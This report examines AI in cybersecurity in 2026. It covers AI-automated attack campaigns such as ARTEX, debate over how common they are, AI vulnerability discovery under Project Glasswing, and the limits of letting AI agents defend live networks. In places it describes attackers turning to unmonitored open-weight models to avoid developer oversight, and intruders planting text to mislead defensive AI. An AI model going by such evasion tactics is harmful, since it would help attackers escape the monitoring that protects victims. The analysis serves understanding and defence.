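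The "marked rise" seems to conflict with what officials said three weeks earlier. When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, Martin reported that officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements could be true if attackers are using AI in a larger share of their attacks while the total number of attacks grows more slowly than the number of known flaws. The agency may also have had better information by late November.

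The FBI followed with a broader warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which treats ARTEX as one example of a shift towards largely automated attacks. It describes campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news digest, reports that the warning names no victims and gives no number of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Earlier that week, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's statement is stronger evidence than a general warning, because an agency that has helped victims recover has seen more than suspicious traffic. The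 public still doesn't know even roughly how many such incidents there were.

### How investigators know that AI was involved

An AI developer can often see what an attacker asked its model to do. Investigators may also get into the attacker's server and find the instructions there. The FBI's information about which models ARTEX users prefer came from such servers. Victims usually have much less evidence, because their records contain only the traffic that reached their systems.

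That traffic can contain clues that an attacker used an AI agent. An agent may change a failed request within seconds, or immediately try a password it has just found. But ordinary software can also act within seconds, and a skilled person with good scripts may produce similar traffic. Investigators can be more confident when they find traces of a particular AI tool. This could bias the known cases towards attackers who use well-known tools carelessly, since others may never be identified as AI users.

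The move to open-weight models makes the problem worse, because an attacker who runs one on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. Analysts also told Johnson that hackers increasingly build custom software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. The best evidence in the early cases came from a company monitoring its own model, and attackers now have good reason to avoid models that are monitored.

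People can also suspect AI where there is no evidence of it. The FBI issued its November alert during a week of disruptions, and the timing made people wonder about a link. Microsoft 365 had an outage on the Thursday, a fault grounded flights across the United States on the Friday, and several large banks had problems on the Monday. That Monday, hackers also used a flaw in a website service to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to the tool, and officials had not connected any of the outages to AI or to a cyberattack.

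Even when there is good evidence that an attacker used AI, "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a criminal who has a chatbot translate one email to an agent that breaks into a hospital after a single instruction. Counting both together shows how many attackers have tried AI, which is probably a large and growing number, but gives little idea of how much damage AI has added.

Security companies' figures need particular care for this reason. CrowdStrike reported an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled" attackers. Depending on how the company counts, the total could include all of a group's attacks once it starts using AI for one task, even those it would have carried out anyway. Loui was more specific, saying that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents, but this doesn't show what share of all groups or attacks they account for.

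The number of ARTEX installations is only a rough guide to the number of attackers. The FBI's November alert cites researchers who had found more than 1,600 control consoles exposed to the internet by early November. ThreatRoundup reports a later count of 8,427, based on scans between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the code, so the withdrawal did not stop people from installing it. The larger count covers nearly six months and may have used a different method, so comparing the two doesn't show how fast the number of attackers grew. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and security testers, and neither count would include consoles hidden behind firewalls.

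### Hutchins's case against the alarm

In a September 2026 MalwareTech essay, Marcus Hutchins argued that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare. He draws on more than a decade of studying criminals' own infrastructure, including the source code behind some of the largest operations, and few people in the debate have seen as much of how attackers work.

Attackers had been moving at "machine speed" for decades before security companies began to advertise protection against it. In 1988 the Morris Worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 also spread without anyone directing it from machine to machine, and reached between 3 and 16 million computers by Hutchins's figures.

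Hutchins also thinks criminals have little reason to build anything with AI. They take the easiest route that works, and they can already buy ready-made services and use methods that succeed often enough. Intrusions were getting faster before generative AI, so the increase in speed doesn't prove him wrong.

Hutchins attributes the constant reports of AI attacks to publicity and marketing rather than to widespread use of AI by attackers. Any attack that involves AI makes the news, while an ordinary phishing attack does not. Security companies also compete to publish on the subject. Hutchins describes asking researchers about alarming claims published under their companies' names and learning that the marketing department had changed the findings.

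Technology sites and security companies spent weeks discussing PromptLock, the "first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that no attacker had ever used. Hutchins did not rule out major AI attacks, however, and promised to be among the first to warn of them if they began.

### What the autumn changed

Hutchins predicted that organisations would face faster versions of existing attacks, and was right about the techniques, since the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Both advise organisations to put basic security first.

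The new evidence also does little to show that AI has made intruders faster once they are inside a network. The FBI's three hours cannot be compared directly with CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes, because the two measurements start at different points. The FBI counts from when the attacker chooses a target, before any break-in, while CrowdStrike counts from when the first machine or account is compromised. A fair test would compare similar attacks with and without AI over the same stages, and Hutchins could not find a reliable one.

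The argument about ready-made services has held up less well. Hutchins assumed that using AI would mean building and maintaining something, and that criminals would rather buy a finished product. ARTEX is a finished product that was free and worked with cheap models, and someone was soon selling a commercial version. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of access to AI models. Criminals' preference for convenience was a good reason to expect slow adoption when AI was inconvenient to use, but it no longer is.

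Hutchins may also have looked for the benefit in the wrong part of the attack. The essay concentrates on how ransomware gangs spread through a network, where the usual routes are simple enough for a script. AI may help more with finding a way in, even though that step was already heavily automated. A conventional scanner mostly checks for weaknesses its programmer anticipated, while an agent can look at an unfamiliar supplier portal, guess what might be wrong with it, and try something else if the guess fails. The autumn's attacks suggest that this is useful even when the weakness is of an old and well-known type.

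The most outdated claim is that AI-automated attacks are extremely rare. When Hutchins made it, the main evidence against it came from companies with something to sell. Since then, the FBI, CISA and the NCSC have all described real incidents, and the Commission has confirmed that it was a victim. Government agencies can also exaggerate threats, but they are not relying on a single company's marketing. AI-assisted attacks may still be a small share of the total, given the enormous volume of ordinary phishing and automated scanning, but it is no longer reasonable to treat attackers' use of AI as mostly hypothetical.

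### The NCSC's assessment to 2028

The year before this wave gives some idea of how attackers normally get in. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents in large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application or remote service, a phishing message, or the misuse of a valid account. Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of its 2025 attack at about £196 million. Public accounts of the AI-assisted cases rarely include financial costs, so it is too early to compare their cost with that of conventional attacks.

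In its annual review, the agency says it is "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), Richard Horne said China was the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and highly likely intended to do so. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied similar accusations.

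The NCSC takes these phrases from a scale that British intelligence analysts share, on which "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90% and "likely" means 55 to 75%. The ransomware forecast is therefore confident, but a single attack would fulfil it, even if that attack did little damage and used AI only in a minor way. Investigators would also have to recognise the use of AI, which the autumn's cases show can be difficult.

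In June 2026 the NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. "At scale" has no exact threshold, so nobody can say precisely when this forecast comes true. But by November the agency was already describing cheap AI agents that exploited familiar weaknesses across several sectors, which is much of what it had expected by 2028.

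## How does AI help defenders find and fix flaws first?

Most of the AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 used weaknesses that somebody could have fixed beforehand. Finding and fixing flaws early is the defensive use of AI with the most public evidence. That evidence is strong for finding flaws but weaker for fixing them, which still takes a lot of human work.

### How an AI system finds and repairs a flaw

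Programmers automated part of the search for flaws long before language models existed. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash, which requires no understanding of the code. A language model can read the code, identify an assumption it relies on (say, that a name never has more than 64 characters), and test what happens when that assumption fails. On a large project, supporting software divides the code among many copies of the model and collects their findings.

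Many of the possible flaws the model reports are not real. Mosk cites research in which models that only read code, without running it, were poor at detecting vulnerabilities. Running the program makes it possible to check memory-safety flaws with almost no effort. In these flaws, a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, which usually causes a crash or sets off an automatic checker. But a payroll system that shows an employee somebody else's salary does not crash. To identify that as a flaw, the model needs information about what the designers intended, and a person may have to confirm the result.

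The model can then propose a patch. The system applies it, retries the input that triggered the flaw, and runs the project's tests. If everything passes, the patch has blocked one known way of triggering the flaw without breaking anything the tests cover. It may still fail to fix the underlying mistake or break an untested feature, so the software's maintainers need to review the patch before accepting it.

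The maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, are often volunteers, and they often don't know the person who finds a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes how the company reports flaws its model finds. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and then writes a detailed report for the maintainers. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to install it.

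### The AI Cyber Challenge

The first large public demonstration came in August 2025, at the end of a two-year contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven finalists had built systems to find flaws in open-source software, prove that the flaws existed and patch them. The rules banned human interaction during the contest, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Theori, which later found Copy Fail, came third.

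For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted 63 flaws in real programs. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Many accounts of the final give lower percentages because DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. These are combined totals, so they don't show how well any one system did.

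The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence that they would be useful outside a contest. They produced patches for 11 of these, all in programs written in Java, but for none of the six in programs written in C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per successful task. A successful task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, or an assessment of somebody else's bug report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. Computing and language models cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws the teams found. One system working alone might cost less per flaw, since the seven teams duplicated much of each other's work. Even $5,000 is cheap for a serious flaw, as companies sometimes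 pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for one.

### Project Glasswing

The contest systems were built specifically to find and fix flaws, but by the following spring a general-purpose model could do much of that work. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source projects. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The project had roughly 50 partners at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

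Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

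Mozilla's result is impressive, but the number of flaws doesn't show how dangerous they were. The severity of the 271 was not public when Aybars Tuncdogan wrote *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for RUSI. The earlier search with Opus found 22 flaws, 14 of them high-severity. Tuncdogan adds that an exploit for a previously unknown browser flaw can sell for between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. If attackers could have built such exploits from even a few of the 271, Mozilla removed flaws that were worth a lot of money to them.

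Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The table tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
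| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Of the 530 reported flaws, 175 went straight to maintainers who had asked to see findings without waiting for a check, so the table is not a strict sequence.

The sharpest drop is at the last stage, where maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. A message on Openwall's open-source security mailing list (2026) quotes Anthropic's tally for flaws of every severity: 1,596 reported to 281 projects, with 97 known to be patched. Subtracting the serious flaws leaves 22 patches for 1,066 less serious ones, or about 2%, so maintainers seem to have dealt with the serious ones first.

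In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found the lack of patches "weird" and suspected "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but outsiders could not check most of its claims in the meantime.

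Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number: many reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic's experience with paying customers supports the last explanation. In three weeks, companies used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

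### Did access to the model improve security?

Finding thousands of flaws does little for security if attackers would never have found them, or if publishing them shows attackers where to look. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, tested this with public records of 177,104 vulnerabilities from January 2024 to October 2026. The study, published in November, follows 13 large American firms with access to Mythos Preview: the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May.

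Disclosures were rising at other firms too, so comparing the 13 firms before and after the launch would exaggerate the model's effect. Mosk's main comparison is with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. The method is called difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change at the firms without access from the change at the firms with it. In simplified form, the equation is:

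log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access + error

*N* is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a given month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences, such as Microsoft having far more software than a router maker. The month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm. *β* is the extra growth at firms that had access. The estimate is 0.784, which means disclosures more than doubled, since e^0.784 is about 2.2. The average firm with access had disclosed 29 vulnerabilities a month before the launch, and the estimate implies about 36 more a month. High-impact vulnerabilities, those that could do the most damage, rose about 2.5 times.

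The timing suggests that the firms were finding new flaws rather than publishing a backlog they already knew about. A firm usually reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed a flaw, and publishes the entry later. The median gap between the two fell from 75 days to 22, whereas clearing out old reports would have lengthened it. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams also rose, from about 4 a month at the average firm to 32. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as the others, so the increase was not limited to the memory-safety flaws that AI can easily confirm.

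Anthropic chose the firms, so this was not a randomised experiment. The Chinese firms are also smaller, have their own AI models, and must report flaws to their government within two days. Mosk found no sign that China had changed its disclosure rules around the launch, and no effect when testing a pretend launch date a year earlier. Both checks make it less likely that the result comes from a pre-existing difference.

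A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, gives an increase of only about 40%. It ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The comparison with Chinese firms also showed fairly modest growth in the first two months, at roughly 27% and 68%, so the shorter period probably explains much of the difference. But Mythos Preview may not account for all of the later growth, because American firms could also use new public models such as GPT-5.6 Sol from the summer, and the Chinese firms could not.

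#### What happened to outside researchers

Large software companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products. These researchers did not have Mythos Preview, and they then had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Researchers in the first group were no more likely than those in the second to stop reporting flaws altogether.

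This could spread the benefit to companies without access, since experienced researchers are now looking at their software instead. But the effect per person is small, with researchers who had mostly worked on the 13 firms' code each reporting about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of that fall may also continue a decline that began in 2025. Outsiders as a group reported more flaws in the 13 firms' products than before, largely because of newcomers.

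#### What happened to attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. It fell because the firms disclosed more vulnerabilities, while the number exploited did not change. For example, if a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers use two of them, the exploited share is 2%. If the company then discloses another 70 that nobody was using, the share falls to 1.2%, although attackers can still use the same two.

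Mosk offers this explanation for the fall but calls it "suggestive rather than established". Exploitation is so rare that the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks on the 13 firms' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

The steady number is still mildly good news. Every disclosure gives attackers information, and publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers could have used the extra flaws against anyone slow to patch, but there is no evidence that they did.

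It is also too early to tell whether defenders are taking zero-days away from attackers. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. Tuncdogan cites research by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. If defenders are now finding the flaws behind these exploits, some attackers will lose them years early, but very little of that would appear in six months of data.

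#### What happened to repairs

Software companies did not become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported. Mosk measured this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys details of flaws from researchers and passes them to the companies concerned. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users also kept up, taking a median of one day to pass on a fix.

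These figures leave out flaws that firms have found but not yet disclosed, and there may be a great many. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to roughly 470 a month, while Anthropic's partners, of which there are around 50, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about their first month. The larger number of partners explains part of this gap. But a company can fix every flaw it discloses on time while its backlog of undisclosed flaws grows.

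Public records also don't show when users install a fix. Many machines were still exposed to Copy Fail weeks after a patch existed. The study gives good evidence that frontier AI helps large software makers find more of their own mistakes, but whether their customers are safer depends on how quickly they install the patches.

### Searching networks as well as code

AI can also look for weaknesses that don't appear in a supplier's code, such as a digital key that a Microsoft customer has forgotten. The British government began a four-week pilot called Project DROMOS to test frontier AI on its own networks, then extended it to live systems. Martin reported in November that the project had found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities" in those systems. Because these were potential issues, staff probably still had to check many of them. The NCSC also plans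 to spend £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

### More patches than people can handle

In the same month, Richard Horne of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Microsoft fixed over 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests that the immediate problem may be that AI finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them.

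Administrators test and install an update as a whole, so one with hundreds of fixes is not hundreds of times more work to install. But if the update breaks something, they have many more changes to check for the cause, and may have to remove all the fixes until they find it. For equipment that has to run continuously, such as a hospital scanner or a factory controller, they also have to find a time to restart it.

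Anyone can ask a chatbot to find bugs in a program and send the answer to its maintainers, and Anthropic says maintainers have received a flood of poor AI-written reports. A false report can take as long to investigate as a real one. Suppose each report takes an hour to check and a volunteer has ten hours a week. If ten reports arrive and nine are real, the volunteer can find all nine flaws. If another 90 worthless AI-written reports arrive and nobody has sorted them, ten hours of checking will uncover about one real flaw on average, so AI will have made the project less secure.

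The reporter can prevent some of this by confirming each flaw before reporting it and including a proposed patch. That moves work from the maintainer to the person with the AI system. The maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the patch, and an attacker could disguise a harmful change as a repair.

Hurried patching can also cause failures. After the run of outages in November, experts told The Straits Times that the surge in emergency patches was now a major cause of some disruptions, because rushed patches change core systems and can fail. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said that companies' patching was causing short-term disruption. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that problems at several organisations appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other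 malfunctions.

So AI could plausibly have led to some of the outages by finding flaws that companies then rushed to patch, breaking something in the process. But an outage after an update doesn't prove that the update fixed a flaw found by AI, and companies broke their own systems with bad updates long before 2026. Nobody has published a count of how many of November's failures happened this way.

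Administrators have to weigh the risk of installing a bad patch against the risk of being attacked while they test it. If AI lets attackers produce exploits sooner after a flaw is disclosed, waiting becomes more dangerous, so it makes sense to test for less time and accept more failures. Anthropic advises organisations to shorten their testing and to adopt measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough records of activity.

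### When the flaw is in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working out the two primes from the result can take far longer than anyone could wait.

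AI had found flaws in cryptographic software before. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It was a mistake in one piece of software, and a patch removed it. The weaknesses announced in December are in the underlying mathematics, so a program can have them even if its programmers made no mistakes.

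The companies told the US government first, and have not named the affected methods or published how they found the weaknesses. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British officials confirmed the discovery affects cryptography now in use and also saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common families of methods. This is cautious advice about what to replace, and doesn't mean that anyone can break all of these systems.

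#### A long replacement

The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These machines use quantum physics to calculate and could one day solve some of the problems that current cryptography relies on. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect the newer standards, which use different mathematics.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting the most sensitive US government systems, urged the operators of those systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. It told them to list where they use the older methods, update the systems that issue and check digital certificates, and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. An organisation may not know everywhere it uses cryptography,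 because it can be inside a door lock, a payment terminal or a program from a supplier that no longer exists. Both ends of a connection must also support the new method before either can rely on it.

Earlier in 2026, an executive order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030 for US federal agencies to replace their cryptography. British authorities aim to upgrade by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Four years is a very short time for governments to replace cryptography, but it is much longer than the nine days it took to patch Copy Fail after it was reported.

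The new standards may also need replacing. In the same week, Anthropic published separate results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. The results provide no practical way to break either one, but the company said it was now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, as Otto reported. The two standards are still the better choice, because the alternative is to keep using methods in which two companies have already found weaknesses. But an organisation that replaces its cryptography now would benefit from being able to replace it more easily next time, which specialists call crypto-agility.

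The companies argue that looking for such weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that adversaries could make the same discoveries. The reasoning is the same as in Project Glasswing, but here the defenders' head start has to last for years instead of 90 days. Even with a head start, moving to new standards won't protect encrypted information that adversaries have already copied. The NSA says they are already collecting it in the hope of reading it later.

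## Why is it harder to let AI defend live systems?

An AI system can search a copy of a program for flaws without disturbing the program's users. Stopping an intruder usually means making quick changes, with incomplete information, to systems that people are working on. Companies already sell AI agents for this job, but there is little independent evidence of how well they do it. Even the NCSC, which is building an automated defence for the whole of Britain, tells organisations not to wait for AI to protect them.

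### From alert to recovery

Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their networks for intruders. Software on laptops and servers raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a program trying to read stored passwords. An analyst works out whether the alert is real and how serious it is, a step called triage. If it is real, someone decides what to do. Containment stops the intruder from spreading, for example by disconnecting a machine or locking an account. During recovery, staff remove whatever the intruder left behind, change stolen passwords and restore the affected systems.

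SOCs have used machine learning for this work for more than a decade. Language models are newer and seem most useful in triage, where they can collect the records related to an alert, compare them with other alerts and write a summary. Hutchins writes in the MalwareTech essay that he knows of no SOC provider that avoids generative AI entirely. An AI system can also recommend a response for a person to approve. Containment is often already automated without a language model, since standard security software can disconnect a machine when a particular alert appears. During recovery, AI can help list the machines and accounts that an intruder touched. Staff still need to be sure the list is complete, because one unchanged password may let the intruder back in.

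People vary widely in how well they defend live systems. In an exercise that CISA described in August 2026, its testers attacked two American organisations at the same time with the same methods. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at a water company caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government services body, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

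Accounts of the exercise differ on how far the attack on the water company got. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, reports that the company stopped the attempts before they could go further. According to IntelFusions, the testers took over the central Windows system that manages accounts and access in both organisations. If so, disconnecting a few machines within minutes was not enough.

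The exercise did not test AI, but AI should be able to reduce the government body's trouble with false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, and an AI system flags 99% of the real ones and 1% of the others. It will flag about 110 alerts, of which 10 are real. That would greatly help an analyst, who could read 110 alerts instead of 10,000. But if the same system disconnected a machine every time it flagged an alert, about 91% of the disconnections would be mistakes.

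There seem to be no published official trials of AI triage or containment on a live network. The nearest British evidence is about searching code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to scan their public code. They got 407 findings for £13,000 in model costs, or about £32 each, although other protections already covered some of the weaknesses. The agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. One team had its agents challenge each other's conclusions, and the agents downgraded one finding after discovering a backup mechanism, but a member of the team still checked every line.

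A SOC analyst needs the same kind of context, but may have only minutes to get it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release from October, mentions that two government pilots also helped detect potential threats. It gives no figures for threats detected or false alarms.

### Chismon's argument

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September 2026 why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' are all political.

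An attacker mostly has to answer technical questions, such as whether an exploit works or whether malware can contact its operator. The answers are usually clear, so an AI agent can try something, see the result and adjust. A failed attempt does the attacker little harm and breaks nothing the attacker depends on.

Defensive work often has no clear signal of success. If an agent disconnects a machine and the alerts stop, the intruder may have gone, moved elsewhere or never been there. The agent can also disrupt the systems it is supposed to protect. Martin gives Chismon's examples of a patch that cuts off staff's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's systems and a defensive mistake that does the same. Because mistakes can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure,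 Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

Defending live systems is a political problem because someone has to decide who pays and who takes the blame. AI may be able to estimate the risk, but it can't make those decisions. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), a technology consultant's commentary on the NCSC post, cites NCSC examples such as finding the money to replace an ageing server and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. The European Commission faced a decision of this kind in October, when it took several of its applications offline to limit an attack.

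Flake's maxim slightly overstates the contrast between the two sides. Chismon counts avoiding detection among the attacker's technical problems, yet an intruder can't easily tell whether an analyst has noticed. This may be one reason GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion in Irregular's tests, despite large gains elsewhere. Some defensive tasks also have a clear result, such as installing a patch, after which a tester can check whether the old exploit still works.

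The argument is strongest during an intrusion. Hutchins disputes much of what officials say about AI attacks but agrees that a defensive agent has the harder job. It has to work out where the intruder is, what they have obtained and whether containment succeeded, while keeping services running and obeying the law. An agent could practise on a cyber range, where its mistakes are harmless, but a range is a poor place to learn which mistakes matter most because it has no real patients or payroll deadlines.

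### Which actions to automate

Chismon still thinks defenders can automate a lot, and offers five tests for judging the risk: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these tests to two tasks, taking each term in its ordinary meaning. The NCSC recommends the first task, summarising threat reports for analysts, as a low-risk place to start.

| Test | Summarising a threat report | Blocking a server |
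|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much the action affects | The people who read the summary | The server and every system that relies on it |
| Impact: how much harm a mistake does | An analyst may miss a warning | Staff or customers may lose a service |
| Criticality: how essential the affected systems are | Low, because no system changes | Low for a test server, very high for hospital records |
| Predictability: whether staff can foresee the result | Errors vary, but their direct effects are limited | Often poor, because staff may not know everything that uses the server |
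| Reversibility: whether staff can undo a mistake | They can read the original report | They can reconnect the server, but can't undo a delayed operation |

If an AI summary leaves out a warning, an analyst who trusts the summary may never open the original and find it. But someone usually has time to notice that mistake, whereas blocking a server can do harm within seconds. How much harm depends on what the server does.

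The same alert can justify automatic action on one machine but not on another. As a rough rule, disconnecting a machine makes sense when the probability that the alert is real, multiplied by the loss that disconnecting would prevent, exceeds the cost of the disruption. Suppose that disconnecting a machine prevents an average loss of $100,000 if the alert is real. Disconnecting a laptop at a cost of $500 in lost work is then justified if the chance of a real attack is more than 0.5%, while disconnecting a server at a cost of $20,000 requires a chance of more than 20%. The AI system in the earlier example, whose alerts were real 9% of the time, could therefore disconnect the laptop but should ask a person about the server.

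Hutchins wants much more automatic containment than most organisations now allow. Alerts about stolen passwords are rarely false, so most of them should trigger an immediate disconnection of the machine and a lock on the account. Staff can reverse either action if it was a mistake, but they can't reverse a ransomware attack across the whole network. A simple rule can do this without generative AI. Staff can also predict what the rule will do, and an intruder can't stop it by planting text for it to read.

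Such rules also change when a person has to take responsibility. Someone can decide in advance that security software may disconnect any office laptop but no payroll server, and answer for that policy instead of for every action. Under similar NCSC guidance on AI agents, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, organisations should record what an agent may do, which "red lines" it must not cross, and when it has to stop and ask for approval. But a language model may interpret even careful instructions in unexpected ways, so denying the agent access to the payroll server is safer than telling it to leave the server alone.

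### The race against breakout time

Waiting for approval gives the intruder more time. The average breakout time that CrowdStrike measured in 2025 was 29 minutes. To contain an intruder before they break out, the defender has to complete every step in time:

alert delay + triage + decision + containment < breakout time

Hutchins imagines an organisation that needs 30 minutes to contain an intruder. Even if the alert appears the moment the intruder enters, and AI makes triage and the decision instant, the average intruder moves on to other systems a minute before containment is complete. Many SOCs also have no authority to disconnect systems themselves. They report the incident to other departments, which then discuss what to do, and this can take days. A product that speeds up only triage does not shorten those delays.

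Language models also take time to process data. At the speeds Hutchins gives for the leading models, one would take between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to process a record as long as his essay. By comparison, the fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds to break out.

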